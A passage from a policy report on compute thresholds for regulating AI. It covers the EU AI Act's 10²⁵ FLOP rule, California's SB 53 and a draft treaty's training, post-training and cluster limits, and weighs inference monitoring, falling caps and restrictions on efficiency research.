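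The rule for later modifications is much looser. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it has to document only the changes and the new training data. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit would be 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the training that turned ordinary models into the first reasoning models would probably fall below this limit. The rule serves its purpose of sparing ordinary businesses from paperwork, but a cap meant to keep models harmless would need a much lower limit.

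The EU can correct some of these errors case by case. The European Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it lacks such capabilities. Such corrections would not be possible under a ban that applies before training.

Ord points out that the EU threshold leads to oversight only when a developer places a model on the EU market, so it may miss models that a company keeps to itself. The Commission interprets placing a model on the market to include some internal uses, such as those essential to a service for other people. A cap on training would avoid the problem, because it would apply before the developer decided what to do with the model.

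California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and uses a revenue test to identify the largest developers. The compute total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. For a model like Grok 4, including post-training roughly doubles the total.

None of these rules counts the compute used to run a finished model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveys existing thresholds and reports that those in the EU, US and UK do not mention inference. Legal scholars have found gaps in thresholds that count only training compute. However, according to Ord, the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risk.

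#### Changes in 2026

The European Commission is legally required to adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when technology makes this necessary. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported in February that the Commission's priorities for the year included reviewing the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

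An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it postpones some of the Act's deadlines, clarifies how the Act works in practice and adds new requirements. In September, Ansari still listed 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold.

The EU's experience is a warning for anyone who plans to rely on revising a cap. The law included a duty to update the threshold from the start, but the threshold had still not changed three years after the drafters chose it.

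### Separate limits for training and post-training

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has three limits, which they describe as best guesses that need further study.

| Limit | What it does | Reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | New training above this needs approval and monitoring | Hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models trained with this much compute have seemed harmless |
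| 10²³ FLOP | Bans larger post-training runs | Prevents large changes to models that already exist |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Bans larger training runs | Slightly below the models near the state of the art in August 2025 |

The draft treaty defines training as anything that adjusts a model's parameters, including pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. It counts either the total number of operations or the equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the count by using less precise numbers.

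Scher and colleagues chose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP partly because they expected models trained with that much compute to be harmless with 2025 methods. They also wanted to leave some room for better methods. They cite DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as a model near the state of the art. The cap is a third of that, so one year of threefold progress would let developers match DeepSeek-V3 within the cap. The true margin depends on how far above DeepSeek-V3 the danger began, which nobody knows. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at the cap will be more capable by the time a treaty takes effect, so negotiators would need a lower cap to get the same protection.

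The post-training limit exists because, by mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP each, and the parameters of many are public. Governments cannot stop people from using those models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can stop people from changing them substantially.

This limit would have ruled out the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 as their developers carried it out. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and Erben and colleagues estimated that post-training accounted for about a fifth of that, or 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is eight times the limit. Grok 4's post-training exceeded the limit about a thousandfold. The limit would still allow most older kinds of fine-tuning, and a more efficient form of reinforcement learning might fit under it. It would not restrict scaffolds or prompting, since they leave the parameters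 unchanged.

The draft sets this limit for each post-training run. A final treaty would also need a cumulative limit, like the EU's, to restrict how far an existing model can improve.

Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its training code, data and a compute estimate in advance. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. This addresses a weakness of a simple cap, which treats a 10²³ FLOP run the same whether it uses old methods or much more efficient new ones. The treaty's technical body could also grant exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

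Ord suggests that a law could cover models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, and also models above a lower limit, such as 10²⁴, if their developers have post-trained them to make good use of a lot of inference. The lower limit would cover many reasoning models without covering every older model of the same size. Ord notes that this would complicate the law and blur a clear line. Another problem is that the lower limit would apply to most leading models, because so many now have reasoning training. Regulators would also have to decide how much of this training is enough for a model to count, and somebody else could add it after the model's release.

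### Limits on running models

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would leave inference on existing models largely unrestricted. In 2025 they thought those models were not obviously capable enough to help much in building superintelligence, and they expected that controlling inference would require more invasive monitoring. The treaty would let inspectors restrict how fast chips exchange data, because training needs much faster connections than inference. This would prevent people from using inference chips for secret training, but would not limit how long a model could work on a dangerous task.

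If someone did train a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett thinks governments would have to monitor inference too. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons or doing AI research, or check that chips ran only approved models. They would have to monitor even small clusters if those could run the dangerous model.

A simple limit on the amount of inference would be a poor substitute, because a popular and harmless service may use far more compute in a day than an attacker needs in a year. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of extra inference may be practical only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. That may be true of some tasks, but it is doubtful as a general rule. The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, without monitoring. In the earlier example, 10,000 long attempts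 by a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP take about 2 × 10²² FLOP. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for training, 16 H100s would do that in about two weeks, or perhaps a few months if they ran at the lower efficiency typical of generating text.

Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference, including identity checks on cloud customers. Commercial providers already use the basic technology behind fifteen of them. But Ansari judges none adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a few large training runs.

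Because limiting inference directly is so difficult, it makes more sense to allow for it when setting the training cap and testing models. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds should account for how much extra inference could improve a model's abilities. *The Inference Gap* recommends evaluations that take the inference budget into account. Ord notes that regulators could rely more on such tests under EU law, which already lets them classify models by capability, but not under SB 53.

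### Lowering the cap over time

A cap can fall on a fixed schedule or in response to evidence. A schedule might reduce the cap by a factor of three every year unless the parties agreed otherwise. Developers could plan for it, and no government could block a reduction by refusing to act. But a schedule based on the wrong rate would become too strict or too weak, and it would not respond to a sudden improvement.

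The draft treaty's technical body could test models trained within the limits to measure how capable a given amount of compute now makes them. It would also watch for new ways to improve old models' performance, such as better prompting. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, and each could veto the change.

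Tests of declared models do not reveal methods that someone is keeping secret. They may also come too late, since lowering the cap will not remove a dangerous model that already exists. Governments would therefore have to act on earlier warning signs, such as a fast rise in ability among models at the cap. They would also have to lower the post-training limit, or better post-training methods would keep improving the existing models.

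Combining the two methods seems better than using either alone. The cap could fall automatically at a rate close to the best estimate of progress, with evidence used to speed up or suspend the reductions.

#### Why this leads to small clusters

Inspectors also have to find the chips that someone could use to exceed a lower cap. The draft treaty would require people to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit on clusters would therefore make a secret training run very slow to reach the cap.

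If the cap falls, the same 16 chips can exceed it sooner. To keep the time at two years, the largest unmonitored cluster has to shrink at the same rate as the cap.

| Years after the start | Cap, falling threefold a year | Largest unmonitored cluster | Cap, falling tenfold a year | Largest unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5 H100s | 10²³ | 1.6 H100s |
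| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 H100s | 10²² | 0.16 of an H100 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 of an H100 | 10²¹ | 0.016 of an H100 |

A single H100 would need monitoring after about two and a half years with threefold annual progress, or after little more than a year with tenfold. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect great difficulty below 100, so even the initial limit of 16 chips would be hard to enforce.

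Eventually the limit would fall low enough to cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and consider it morally undesirable to try. Revising the cap can therefore delay dangerous AI by several years at most, unless progress in methods slows down or reaches a point where the required compute can't fall any further.

### Restricting efficiency research

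This is the main reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Their treaty would apply to work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for splitting a training run among many sites, and the design of better AI chips. Countries would have to ban the most dangerous projects and monitor the rest. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

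They also worry about sudden jumps in progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size could arrive without warning, and a margin based on the average rate might be too small. They worry especially about new methods that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference. An approach other than deep learning might need so little compute that no cap would work.

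#### Can governments enforce it?

Small groups can do important research with ordinary computers, and a government could hide such a group from its rivals. Scher and colleagues reply that relatively few people can advance the frontier. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. Governments could interview these researchers, keep track of where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Inspectors checking approved training runs might also notice an unfamiliar method.

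The reply is convincing for large secret projects, which need many people and chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a small team working on a different approach to AI would be harder to detect. They estimate that around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so the number of people to watch could be much larger than a few thousand. The restrictions might also have to cover people who prepare training data.

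Most scientists want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban on funding and publication could slow progress considerably even if some secret work continued.

#### What would it cost?

The treaty would delay beneficial uses of more capable AI and impose losses on AI companies and their investors. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks but try to limit them by letting people continue to use existing models, make new chips and develop specialised systems. That would preserve much of the value of current AI, but the world would still go without discoveries that only a more capable general system could make.

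Whether these restrictions are justified depends mostly on how large the danger is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. A government that thinks the risk is much smaller, or expects better defences to contain it, would have little reason to ban a whole field of research. Barnett acknowledges that strict monitoring is less useful to governments willing to accept less safety.

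#### Scientific freedom

Scher and colleagues describe restrictions on research as "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they defend this one with precedents from other dangerous technologies. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. In 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to do some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After the Cold War, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

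These examples show that governments and scientists have sometimes accepted limits on research, but none is a close match for AI research, which is spread across many private companies and universities and produces results useful in almost every industry. The legal basis for such limits is also uncertain in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the secrecy rule violated the right to free speech.

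A government could also abuse the power to track researchers and inspect their work. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of fewer than ten people. That comparison supports their case only if superintelligence is likely to arrive without a treaty. They also argue that narrow legal powers, openness and international oversight would reduce the risk of abuse. These safeguards would matter either way, because officials would have to keep redefining which research was forbidden as the field changed.
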